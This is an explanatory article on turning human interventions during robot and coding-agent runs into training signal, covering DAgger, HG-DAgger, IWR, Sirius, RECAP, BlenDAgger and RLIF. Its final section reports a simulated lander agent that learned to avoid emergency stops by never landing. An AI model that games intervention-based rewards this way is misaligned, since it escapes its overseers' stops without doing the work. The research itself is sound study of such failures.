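# Human interventions and takeovers during agent runs as a training signal

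## What an intervention is and what it records

In machine learning, an intervention is when a person stops, corrects or replaces an automated agent during a task. For example, a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, an operator steers a robot arm that is about to jam, or a programmer halts a coding agent that is rewriting the wrong file. People intervene to finish the task or prevent damage, but interventions can also be used as training data, because each one records when someone found the agent's behaviour unacceptable and often what they wanted instead.

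An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy is the rule or trained model that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed. A run is one attempt at a task, made up of successive steps (the technical literature mostly uses "trajectory"). A training signal is any information that determines how the training procedure changes the policy, such as an action to copy or a score.

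The simplest way to train a policy from people is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task many times, a recorder stores each state the expert met along with the action the expert took there, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to those pairs, much as one would fit a classifier to labelled photographs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the basic version as a search through a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies for the one that disagrees with the expert least often. For $n$ expert runs of $T$ steps each, with states $s$ and expert actions $a$:

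$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

Nothing in this formula measures whether the task succeeded.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward. The usual objective is the expected discounted sum $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)]$, where $r$ is the reward and the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the future reward the agent can expect from there, and the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Training also requires working out which earlier steps raised or lowered a later reward. This problem is called credit assignment, and it is hardest when the only reward is a pass or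 a fail at the end.

### Compounding error and DAgger

A cloned policy has learned only from situations the expert encountered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a resulting failure in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a situation that never appeared in the expert's runs. Collecting more expert runs did not help, because the expert never got stuck in those either.

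The damage can grow faster than the length of the run. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Then the total expected cost $J$ of the policy $\pi$, against that of the expert $\pi^*$, obeys

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound follows because the policy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each of the $T$ steps. After that mistake it may be in an unfamiliar state and go wrong on all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost on a run of 100 steps and 1,000 units on a run of 1,000 steps, which is as bad as failing at every step. Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, so a better proof for plain cloning would not remove it in general.

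DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy Ross and colleagues propose. It moves the expert's labels to the states the learner actually reaches:

1. Clone a first policy from expert runs.
2. Let the current policy attempt the task and record the states it visits. Optionally the expert's choice replaces the policy's at some steps, with a probability $\beta_i$ that shrinks from round to round.
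3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever policy does best on validation runs.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and given enough data in each round, some policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

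Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy in the class on the states that the learners visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and performs every remaining step. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and error grows in proportion to $T$. If the mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

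In the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human steering as the expert, extra expert laps again did not improve the cloned policy. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

Later theory has narrowed the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that being able to query an expert does not help in the worst case without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning alone can achieve error that grows only linearly with the length of the run when it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the class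 $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner could see only part of the state, cloning got markedly worse with length and DAgger less so. The more likely cause was that the policy class could not represent the expert.

That condition is common when the expert is a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a human driver has many channels of information that the policy lacks. As a result, there may be no policy in the class that can copy the driver exactly. The case for correcting a learner on its own states therefore holds up for human supervision, but it depends on that mismatch and on mistakes being recoverable, not on a general law that cloning fails quadratically.

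### Signals from the middle of a run

DAgger requires a lot of work from its expert. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that receives 20 commands a second. A 30-second task leaves a person 600 states to relabel for every run, and they must guess the correct arm movement in each. If the person instead labels live while the policy drives a car, their suggestions don't move the car, so they never feel the consequences. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) reports that this leads to delayed responses and overcorrections. One alternative is to let the person take the controls whenever they see fit, as HG-DAgger does.

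Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, too few labels. If a run of 300 steps ends in failure, the outcome provides one label for the whole run and doesn't identify the bad step. An interruption at step 140 narrows the search before the run ends, because the person was reacting either to something in the first 140 steps or to something they expected to happen right after. It also requires no separate labelling session, since the person was already supervising the run.

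Intervening requires the human to stay alert. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that letting the human choose when to intervene reduces this burden but does not eliminate it, and Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the person cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

### Four pieces of information

Spencer and colleagues use the example of a rally car. The human watches while the car keeps to the middle of the track, grabs the controls when it starts to skid, steers it back, and then lets the autopilot resume. A system that stored only the corrective steering would lose when the human took over, the period before that when they didn't intervene, and when they handed back control.

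The moment of an intervention is the easiest part to record, but also the easiest to read too much into. Mandlekar and colleagues found it informative in robot manipulation because people tend to step in where the arm is struggling to enter a "bottleneck", a part of the task, such as inserting a coffee pod, where only a precise sequence of movements works. People also step in for other purposes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish a protective withdrawal, which only prevents harm, from a demonstration of how to recover, and they want the type of intervention recorded.

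A correction given as actions is close to the data DAgger collects, which is an expert's choice of action in a state the learner's own actions led to. A correction in words can also include a reason, a general rule, or a pointer to an earlier mistake, but someone or something must translate it into actions before a policy can copy it.

Steps without an intervention make up the largest part of the record, but each one provides the weakest signal. Spencer and colleagues treat the agent's actions in these steps as "good enough" rather than correct, because the human might have acted differently. Even this assumes that the human was watching, since someone who has left the room doesn't intervene either.

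The point at which a person hands back control marks the end of the correction and a state from which they trust the agent to continue. Recording it also helps assign credit correctly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how crediting a success to the whole run can reinforce a bad grasp if the robot's grip started to slip and a person completed the lift. Gao and colleagues recommend that the log separate the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments, and keep both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed. A success still counts as assisted if the agent finished the task alone after a person intervened.

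In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one user prompt can trigger many calls to the model and to tools, and Anthropic's documentation describes a monitoring log that links all of them to that prompt. The log timestamps every prompt but redacts the text by default, so a company may know when a user typed a correction but not what it said. When the agent needs permission to use a tool, the log stores the decision and its source, which can be the user or a preset rule. Of these decisions, only a user's refusal is an intervention. For Cowork, a related product, Anthropic lists the fields recorded for such a decision as the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, accept or reject, and the source, with no field for a reason.

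Undoing the work later leaves an even coarser record. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each user prompt, so a user can rewind to a prompt but not to an individual agent step. Rewinding also doesn't undo file changes that the agent made through shell commands. When the user rewinds the conversation, the old prompt returns to the input box for editing, and the user's edits to it may be the only correction they give.

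| Event | Moment | Correction | Silence before it | Handing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes, to the step | Yes, as actions | Yes, if the log keeps the agent's own steps | Yes, when the person releases control |
| Bare stop | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless the person restarts the agent |
| Typed correction | Yes, the time of the message | Yes, as words | Yes | Usually at once, since the message sets the agent going again |
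| Refused permission | Yes, tied to one proposed action | Only that the person did not want this action | Partly: the log shows earlier approvals, but a standing rule may have granted them | Varies: the agent tries something else or waits |
| Later undo | Only the time of the undo, plus the prompt the user went back to | Only that the result was unwanted, unless the user rewrites the prompt | Little, since the person may have looked only at the end | Yes, if a new prompt follows |

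### The wrong configuration file

In a hypothetical run, a user asks a coding agent for a longer timeout on a test server. For eleven steps the agent reads and searches files sensibly. At step 12 it mistakenly edits the live server's configuration file. No error message appears, and the test server behaves as before, so the agent spends steps 13 to 30 looking for a fault in code that was correct. At step 31 the user interrupts and types that the agent changed the wrong file and should edit the test server's settings.

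The error began at step 12 (its onset), and the intervention came at step 31, a lag of 19 steps. The record shows when the intervention came, but a training procedure has to work out where the error began. Penalising the last action before the interruption punishes a reasonable piece of debugging. Spreading the blame over the whole run also punishes the eleven good steps before the error. Treating silence as approval is the most awkward rule, because it labels the edit that caused the error "good enough". The typed words help more than the timing here because they name the file, and searching the run for edits to that file leads back to step 12. That search would not have been possible if the person had stopped the run without comment.

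How much an intervention says about onset depends on what people react to. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, split the supervisor into a gate $g$, the probability of stepping in given the recent history, and a correction policy $\pi_h$, which picks the human's actions. With $\pi_\theta$ for the agent's own policy, what then happens in a run is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi' = g\,\pi_h + (1-g)\,\pi_\theta$$

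In the study, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in all. Measured against a reference policy the team trained, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The study is small and its measure of action quality is a learned estimate, but the pattern fits the user at step 31, who reacted to 18 steps without progress. Estimating the onset then means reasoning backwards from the stall.

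It is also uncertain whether different people, or one person on different days, would step in at the same point and ask for the same thing. The corrections in the robot study were on average worse than the demonstrations people gave, and they sometimes used a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy had learned to grasp it from the right. With coding agents, the timing may also vary. One user might read every change as it appears and stop the agent at step 12, another might half watch and stop it at step 31, and a third might let it finish and repair the file by hand the next morning. If silence counts as approval, the first user has labelled the edit bad and the other two have labelled the same edit good.

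## Copying what the human did after taking over

When a person takes over from a robot and corrects the problem, the simplest way to learn from the takeover is to treat the person's actions as extra demonstrations and train the robot to imitate them. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues published in 2018, does this, and robotics papers in 2026 still use it as the baseline.

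### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues objected to the way DAgger splits control between the driver and the policy during data collection. If $\beta$, the chance that the expert's action replaces the policy's, is between 0 and 1, the driver's steering takes effect on only some steps. This feels like lag, and drivers adjust to it, so their recorded actions stop being a good example of normal driving. Switching repeatedly between two stable controllers can also make a system unstable. A larger $\beta$ gives the driver more control, but at $\beta = 1$ the driver does everything and the method is plain cloning again. Kelly and colleagues saw no clear way to pick a good value in advance.

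Their alternative gives the switch to the human:

1. Clone a first policy from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive while the human watches.
3. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer back to safety with sole control, and then hand back.
4. Store only the steps that the human controlled.
5. At the end of the round, add these steps to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and start again.

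If $x_t$ is the full state, $o_t$ the part of it that the policy observes, $\pi_H$ the human's policy and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of states the human considers safe, the data from round $i$ are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) : x_t \notin \mathcal{P}\}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ exists only in the driver's head, so Kelly and colleagues tried to approximate it. Their policy is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that do the same job, and the networks tend to disagree in situations that the training data barely cover. With $C_t$ for the covariance matrix of their outputs, the "doubt" of the policy is

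$$d(o_t) = \|\mathrm{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

The system logs the doubt each time the driver takes over. The safety threshold is the mean of the last quarter of that log, because the latest takeovers involve policies most like the final one. Any delay in the driver's reaction affects the threshold, since the log records the doubt at the takeover rather than when the error began.

In the experiments, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps and received about 2,000 more labelled steps in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose later rounds were erratic. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag caused this, because the human's share of control was shrinking in those rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy collided once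 and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so these counts are very weak evidence, and the paper presents them as grounds for further testing. The evidence for the doubt threshold is stronger. In simulation, policies collided about 12 times as often per metre when they started in states above the threshold as when they started below it.

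The policy in the HG-DAgger study received seven numbers as input, whereas many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Later work has still let the human decide when to take over, as HG-DAgger did, but has changed how the data is used.

### Weighting the steps

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this makes each retrained policy drift away from the last one and fail in new places, where nobody has yet given a correction. In their account the person is a curator, who uses takeovers to shape a collection $q$ of runs $\xi$:

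$$q = \arg\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{q(\xi)}[\log R(\xi)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(\xi) \,\|\, p_{\pi_\theta}(\xi)]$$

Here $R$ is the return of a run, $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of runs that the current policy would produce alone, and the KL term measures how far the collection differs from that distribution. The person wants successful runs that stay close to what the robot already does. Retraining then teaches the policy to imitate the collection. If the collection leaves out the robot's own steps, it differs greatly from what the policy would produce alone.

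Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps all the steps but draws half of every training batch from the human-controlled ones. If the human controlled one step in ten, each of those steps counts nine times as much as each of the rest.

They tested this on a simulated arm that had to thread a rod through a ring. The starting policy succeeded 58.0% of the time. After three rounds of takeovers by a single operator, IWR reached 87.3% and HG-DAgger 75.3%. Using the same amount of human control for complete demonstrations gave 76.7%, so copying only the takeovers was no better than collecting more demonstrations. Keeping the robot's steps without reweighting gave 74.7%. IWR also reached 87.3% when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, which suggests that its advantage came from the weighting rather than from better takeovers. With three operators on a coffee-machine task, the averages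 were 87.5% for IWR, 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for full demonstrations. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they somewhat overstate how well every method performs.

IWR still copies the robot's steps from just before a takeover, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this in a system called Sirius. It sorts steps into four classes: demonstrations, human steps after a takeover, robot steps shortly before a takeover, and all other robot steps. If class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and the designers want it to make up a share $P^*(c)$ of the training, every step in it gets the weight

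$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

The target share is one half for human steps after a takeover and zero for the 15 robot steps before it. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the other robot steps make up the rest. The 15-step window is based on the operator's average reaction time of about 2 seconds.

For a hypothetical log with 20% demonstrations, 10% human steps, 10% robot steps just before a takeover and 60% other robot steps, the three methods would divide their training as follows.

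| Method | Demonstrations | Human steps after takeover | Robot steps just before takeover | Other robot steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| IWR | 11% | 50% | 6% | 33% |
| Sirius | 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm, where they evaluated one training run per method over 32 trials. Treating any of the three special classes as ordinary robot steps made the policy worse. Success peaked when human steps made up half of the training, perhaps because a larger share leaves too little variety. The team also capped the memory at 500 runs, although one simulated task had produced over 3,000. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions was the only discarding rule tested that worked as well as keeping everything.

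Giving zero weight to the steps just before an intervention relies on a guess about when the error began. Only one operator supervised each task, and a slower operator would need a longer window. In the example of the wrong configuration file, the human interrupted at step 31, so a 15-step window would cover steps 16 to 30. It would drop a stretch of reasonable debugging and keep the mistaken edit at step 12 as an ordinary step to copy.

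Keeping the robot's autonomous steps in the training data doesn't always help either. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) used IWR in simulation, but on their real robot the policy got worse when they included autonomous segments, so they replaced those segments with the original demonstrations. They think this was probably because the real robot's unassisted behaviour was poorer. The steps a robot takes before a human intervenes are therefore worth copying only when the policy is already fairly good.

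### RECAP

As *SimPT* (2026) points out, the cloning updates in HG-DAgger and similar methods do not directly use whether an autonomous run succeeded or failed. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds this information. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

The robot attempts the task many times. In some runs an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes. A person labels each run as a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward at every step up to the last step $T$:

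$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t = T \text{ and the run succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & t = T \text{ and the run failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second, smaller network learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the camera images and the instruction. On a run that is going well, this value $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps left, and the large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ pulls it far down when failure is likely. The advantage of an action compares predictions $N = 50$ steps apart:

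$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, because the robot moved faster than expected. If the robot instead fumbles and the prediction rises to 430, the advantage is $-80$.

During training, the VLA receives extra text with each example: "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from autonomous runs counted as positive. The VLA learns by ordinary imitation to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is working, the VLA always receives the positive text, which prompts it to take the kind of action that went with better-than-usual progress.

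Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from this test and label them all positive, whatever the value network predicts. They say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the run. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and get past situations that the robot wouldn't solve by trial and error. Finer qualities, such as speed, have to come from the robot's own runs, in their view.

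RECAP more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. These gains are relative to the same model after it trained on demonstrations but before it learned from its own runs. Throughput on box assembly doubled after two rounds, each with 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with corrections.

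It is unknown how much of this came from the corrections, because the team did not train a version without them on either the espresso or the varied laundry task. The espresso data contained 429 runs with corrections and 414 autonomous ones, and the varied laundry data contained 287 with corrections and 450 autonomous ones. On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the team used only autonomous runs, and throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds, so RECAP can work without corrections. In another experiment, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and reached 97% success. According to the main text, that result came from reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction runs for the same experiment.

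*VLA-Precision* (2026) comes closer to separating the two sources, using a different method on four precision tasks. The full method reached 96.25% success without human help. Success fell to 20.00% when the team removed the part that copies corrections, and to 26.25% when they removed a preference signal from the value estimator. This is good evidence that copying mattered in that system, but it doesn't measure the total value of having corrections, because the test removed a training term while keeping the human's help during the runs.

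*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses the person's steps as demonstrations. It applies the outcome label only to the steps the robot takes after the person hands back control, to avoid crediting the robot with a success that the person rescued.

### Blending instead of switching

All of these methods hand full control to the human. In BlenDAgger, the method of Smith and colleagues, the human still decides when to intervene, but the robot then executes a weighted average of the two commands:

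$$\pi(x_t) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \alpha_t\,\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on how similar the two commands are ($S$), how confident the policy is ($C$), and how hard the human pushes the controller ($M$, from 0 to 1). The policy counts as confident when the current camera view resembles its training data. The target weight is the product $f(S,M)\,f(C,M)$, with

$$f(w, M) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-10\,(w - M - 0.5))}$$

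If the human nudges gently ($M = 0.2$) in the direction a confident policy was already taking ($S = C = 1$), the robot keeps about 91% of the control. If the human pushes as hard as they can, the robot's share drops to almost zero. The system computes a separate weight for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths each one over time. The system stores the blended action and trains the policy on it.

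After five rounds with expert operators, BlenDAgger succeeded more often than HG-DAgger at scooping almonds into a bag (50% vs. 15%) and putting a can in a cupboard (70% vs. 40%), over 20 trials each. On an easy simulated task, both methods leveled off at about 90%. BlenDAgger's transitions between robot and human were 57% smoother, and its corrections stayed closer to movements already in the training data.

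This seems to contradict Kelly and colleagues, who warned that people overcorrect when they lose authority over the controls, but BlenDAgger gives way when the human pushes. In a simulated coffee task, the robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the human's command, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger and 1.15 seconds under a fixed half-and-half blend. Despite its delay, the fixed blend trained a better policy than HG-DAgger, with 15% success against 5% in the third round, so most of the benefit may come from corrections that the policy can imitate easily. However, both operators helped write the paper, and the absolute success rates on this task are low.

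Under blending the executed action is no longer what the person wanted, so the log also has to store the human's own command.

### Whether the correction is good enough to copy

HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RECAP all assume that the human's actions after a takeover are worth imitating. Giving a good demonstration at that point is difficult because the person has to start with the robot in an awkward position, often close to failure. This is consistent with the lower quality that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured in corrections.

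The clearest failure is in *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, where an operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset takes over a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Before handing over control, the system pauses the robot so that the operator can match its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adjusting before they make progress. A policy trained on this data with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained without any takeovers, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster. It also became hesitant, which is consistent with it having copied the operators' hesitation.

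ROVE splits each run into the robot's part, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery itself. It places the failure penalty at the end of the adaptation and trains a value estimator that is biased towards the better outcomes in the data. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. With other settings equal, moving the penalty back to the moment of takeover reduced whiteboard success from 65% to 50%. That difference is only three trials out of 20, so the evidence for exactly where to place the penalty is weak. The evidence that plain copying fails is stronger, since it failed on both tasks. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which software detects and deletes the awkward transitions around each takeover before training.

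The skill of the person making the corrections also matters. Smith and colleagues asked 14 people with little robotics experience to correct their robot. Training with HG-DAgger on these novices' corrections reduced full success at almond scooping to zero in both rounds tested. BlenDAgger improved the policy with novice data, but less than with expert data.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, show that quality also varies within a single task. They compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. People moved in much the same way when picking the knot up, but their actions scattered in the states that required precision. Robot operators tend to take over at just such bottlenecks, so the corrections may be least consistent where the robot needs them most. Their algorithm uses the scatter to decide how closely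 to copy. If $\beta(s)$ is now the average human action in state $s$, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ its standard deviation and $\kappa$ a constant, the policy must satisfy

$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \leq \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

The robot has to stay close to what people did in situations where their actions agree, but elsewhere it can follow its own estimate of what earns reward. This rule cut the time to reach 90% success by at least half compared with HIL-SERL, a leading method that also learns from human takeovers but without it.

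Corrections can still be useful training data. Across the seven tasks in *AutoIntervene* (2026), corrections aimed at the robot's own failures improved the policy more than extra complete demonstrations, whether a person or the system decided when to switch control. The assumption holds reasonably well when a practised operator controls an arm and a gripper. It is least reliable for robots with complicated bodies, for novice operators and in the first moments after a takeover.

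### Recovery without avoidance

Even a perfect correction only covers what happens after the takeover. If a driver grabs the wheel during a skid, the stored steps show how to steer out of it, but not that the car should have slowed down before the bend, because the human wasn't driving then. A cloned policy could learn to enter every bend too fast and then recover well.

How much this matters depends on how easily the mistake can be undone. If the robot can pick up a dropped sock in two seconds, knowing how to do that is nearly as good as not dropping it. If the mistake breaks a glass or changes a live server, a demonstration of cleaning up is a poor substitute for one of avoiding the mistake. It also depends on how quickly the human takes over. Someone who takes over before the error has done any harm does demonstrate avoidance, since their first action replaces the bad one. When the takeover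 comes later, more of the correction is repair.

Reweighting the data does not provide a better action for the steps before a takeover. Sirius only stops the policy from copying those steps. RECAP can label a bad step negative if the value network's estimate drops there, but it still needs another run in which the robot or a demonstrator handled the same situation well. Copying corrections also becomes less useful as the robot improves. Amin and colleagues used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert operators, who found it hard to step in.

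Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, criticise HG-DAgger and IWR for doing nothing to suppress the actions that made a person intervene. Their method also trains a value function to score those actions low. Earlier, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned interventions into constraints on the learner's value function, so the learner gets information from the decision to take over even before the human has shown what to do.

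## Using the takeover itself as a penalty or a reward

An agent can learn from a person's decision to take over, even if it never copies the correction that follows. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to fix it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car only to brake, but penalizing whatever led to the takeover could teach it to avoid such situations.

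### RLIF

RLIF is short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. It needs no measure of success at the task, because the takeovers supply the only reward:

$$r_{t-1} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person steps in at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After stepping in, the person can control the robot for a few steps and then hand back. All the steps go into the training data, including the person's. Luo and colleagues train on them with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that some other policy chose. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, by adding the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next step:

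$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

A penalty on one step therefore lowers the estimates for the steps before it. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a car enters a bend too fast. Three steps later it is skidding, and the driver grabs the wheel. Counting back from the takeover, the last three steps get −1, −0.9 and −0.81, and the decision to enter the bend fast gets −0.73. If, over many runs, a fast entry leads to this takeover 80% of the time and a slow entry 10%, the estimates for the two entries are about −0.58 and −0.07. The policy therefore learns to slow down before the bend, even though the driver never demonstrated it.

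Comparing runs is essential because one run isn't enough to identify the bad step. In the example of the wrong configuration file, the penalty would fall on step 30, the harmless debugging step just before the interruption. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Luo and colleagues used, that step would get −1, while the mistaken edit at step 12 would get only −0.83. The estimates become useful only with other runs in which the agent edited the right file and nobody interrupted.

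### What RLIF assumes about people

The theory behind RLIF gives the person two policies. One, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, is how they act at the controls. The other, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the standard by which they judge the robot, and it may be much better. A clumsy operator can still recognise clumsy driving. The person steps in when, by that standard, their own action would beat the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$:

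$$P(\text{step in} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is above one half, and the simulations use values such as 0.95. Let $V$ be the expected return of a policy from the start of the task, $V^*$ the best possible return, and $\tilde\pi$ a policy that maximises the RLIF reward. Then

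$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \leq \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's two policies. For DAgger, the same analysis gives a bound with only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. A policy that copies the person inherits the limits of their skill, while RLIF is limited by whichever is better, their skill or their judgement. That is how it can outperform the person correcting it.

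The guarantee depends on the supervisor reacting to the current action in every state, even when nothing dangerous is happening.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on a robot hand that rotates a pen and on two walking robots. They used three supervisors of different skill for each task, and the table shows the average over the three. The pen scores are success rates in percent. For the walking robots, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

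| Task | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 64.8 |

RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger was largest with poor supervisors. On the hopper task, with a supervisor who reached only about 15% of the expert score, RLIF trained a policy that scored 108.0, against 25.2 for HG-DAgger. On both walking tasks, HG-DAgger did worse on average than behavior cloning, because copying weak supervisors made the policy worse.

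This comparison favours RLIF because its simulated supervisor used a near-optimal value function to decide when to step in. The supervisor for the DAgger methods stepped in when the robot's action differed enough from its own, so those methods had no access to the value function. When Luo and colleagues gave RLIF worse value functions, its score on the walker task with the weakest supervisor fell from 102.9 to 66.8 and then to 33.6. RLIF's advantage shrank, but 33.6 is still well above the 11.9 that HG-DAgger reached with an equally skilled supervisor.

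The hopper result with random takeovers is odd, since random timing carries no information about errors. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies mostly to the robot's own steps, while the expert demonstrations loaded at the start all get a reward of 0. The reward would then favour expert-like behaviour no matter when the person steps in. Some of RLIF's success may therefore come from the demonstrations rather than the timing of takeovers.

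RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human operator. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the robot learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached a 95% success rate.

### RIFT

An agent can avoid being stopped without doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Their supervisor can only press an emergency stop, and does so when the craft descends too quickly near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every stop but never landed.

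They explain the problem geometrically. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability of a stop after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d$ be the visitation distribution of a policy, which records how often it takes each action in each state. The rate of stops is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}[\phi(s,a)]$$

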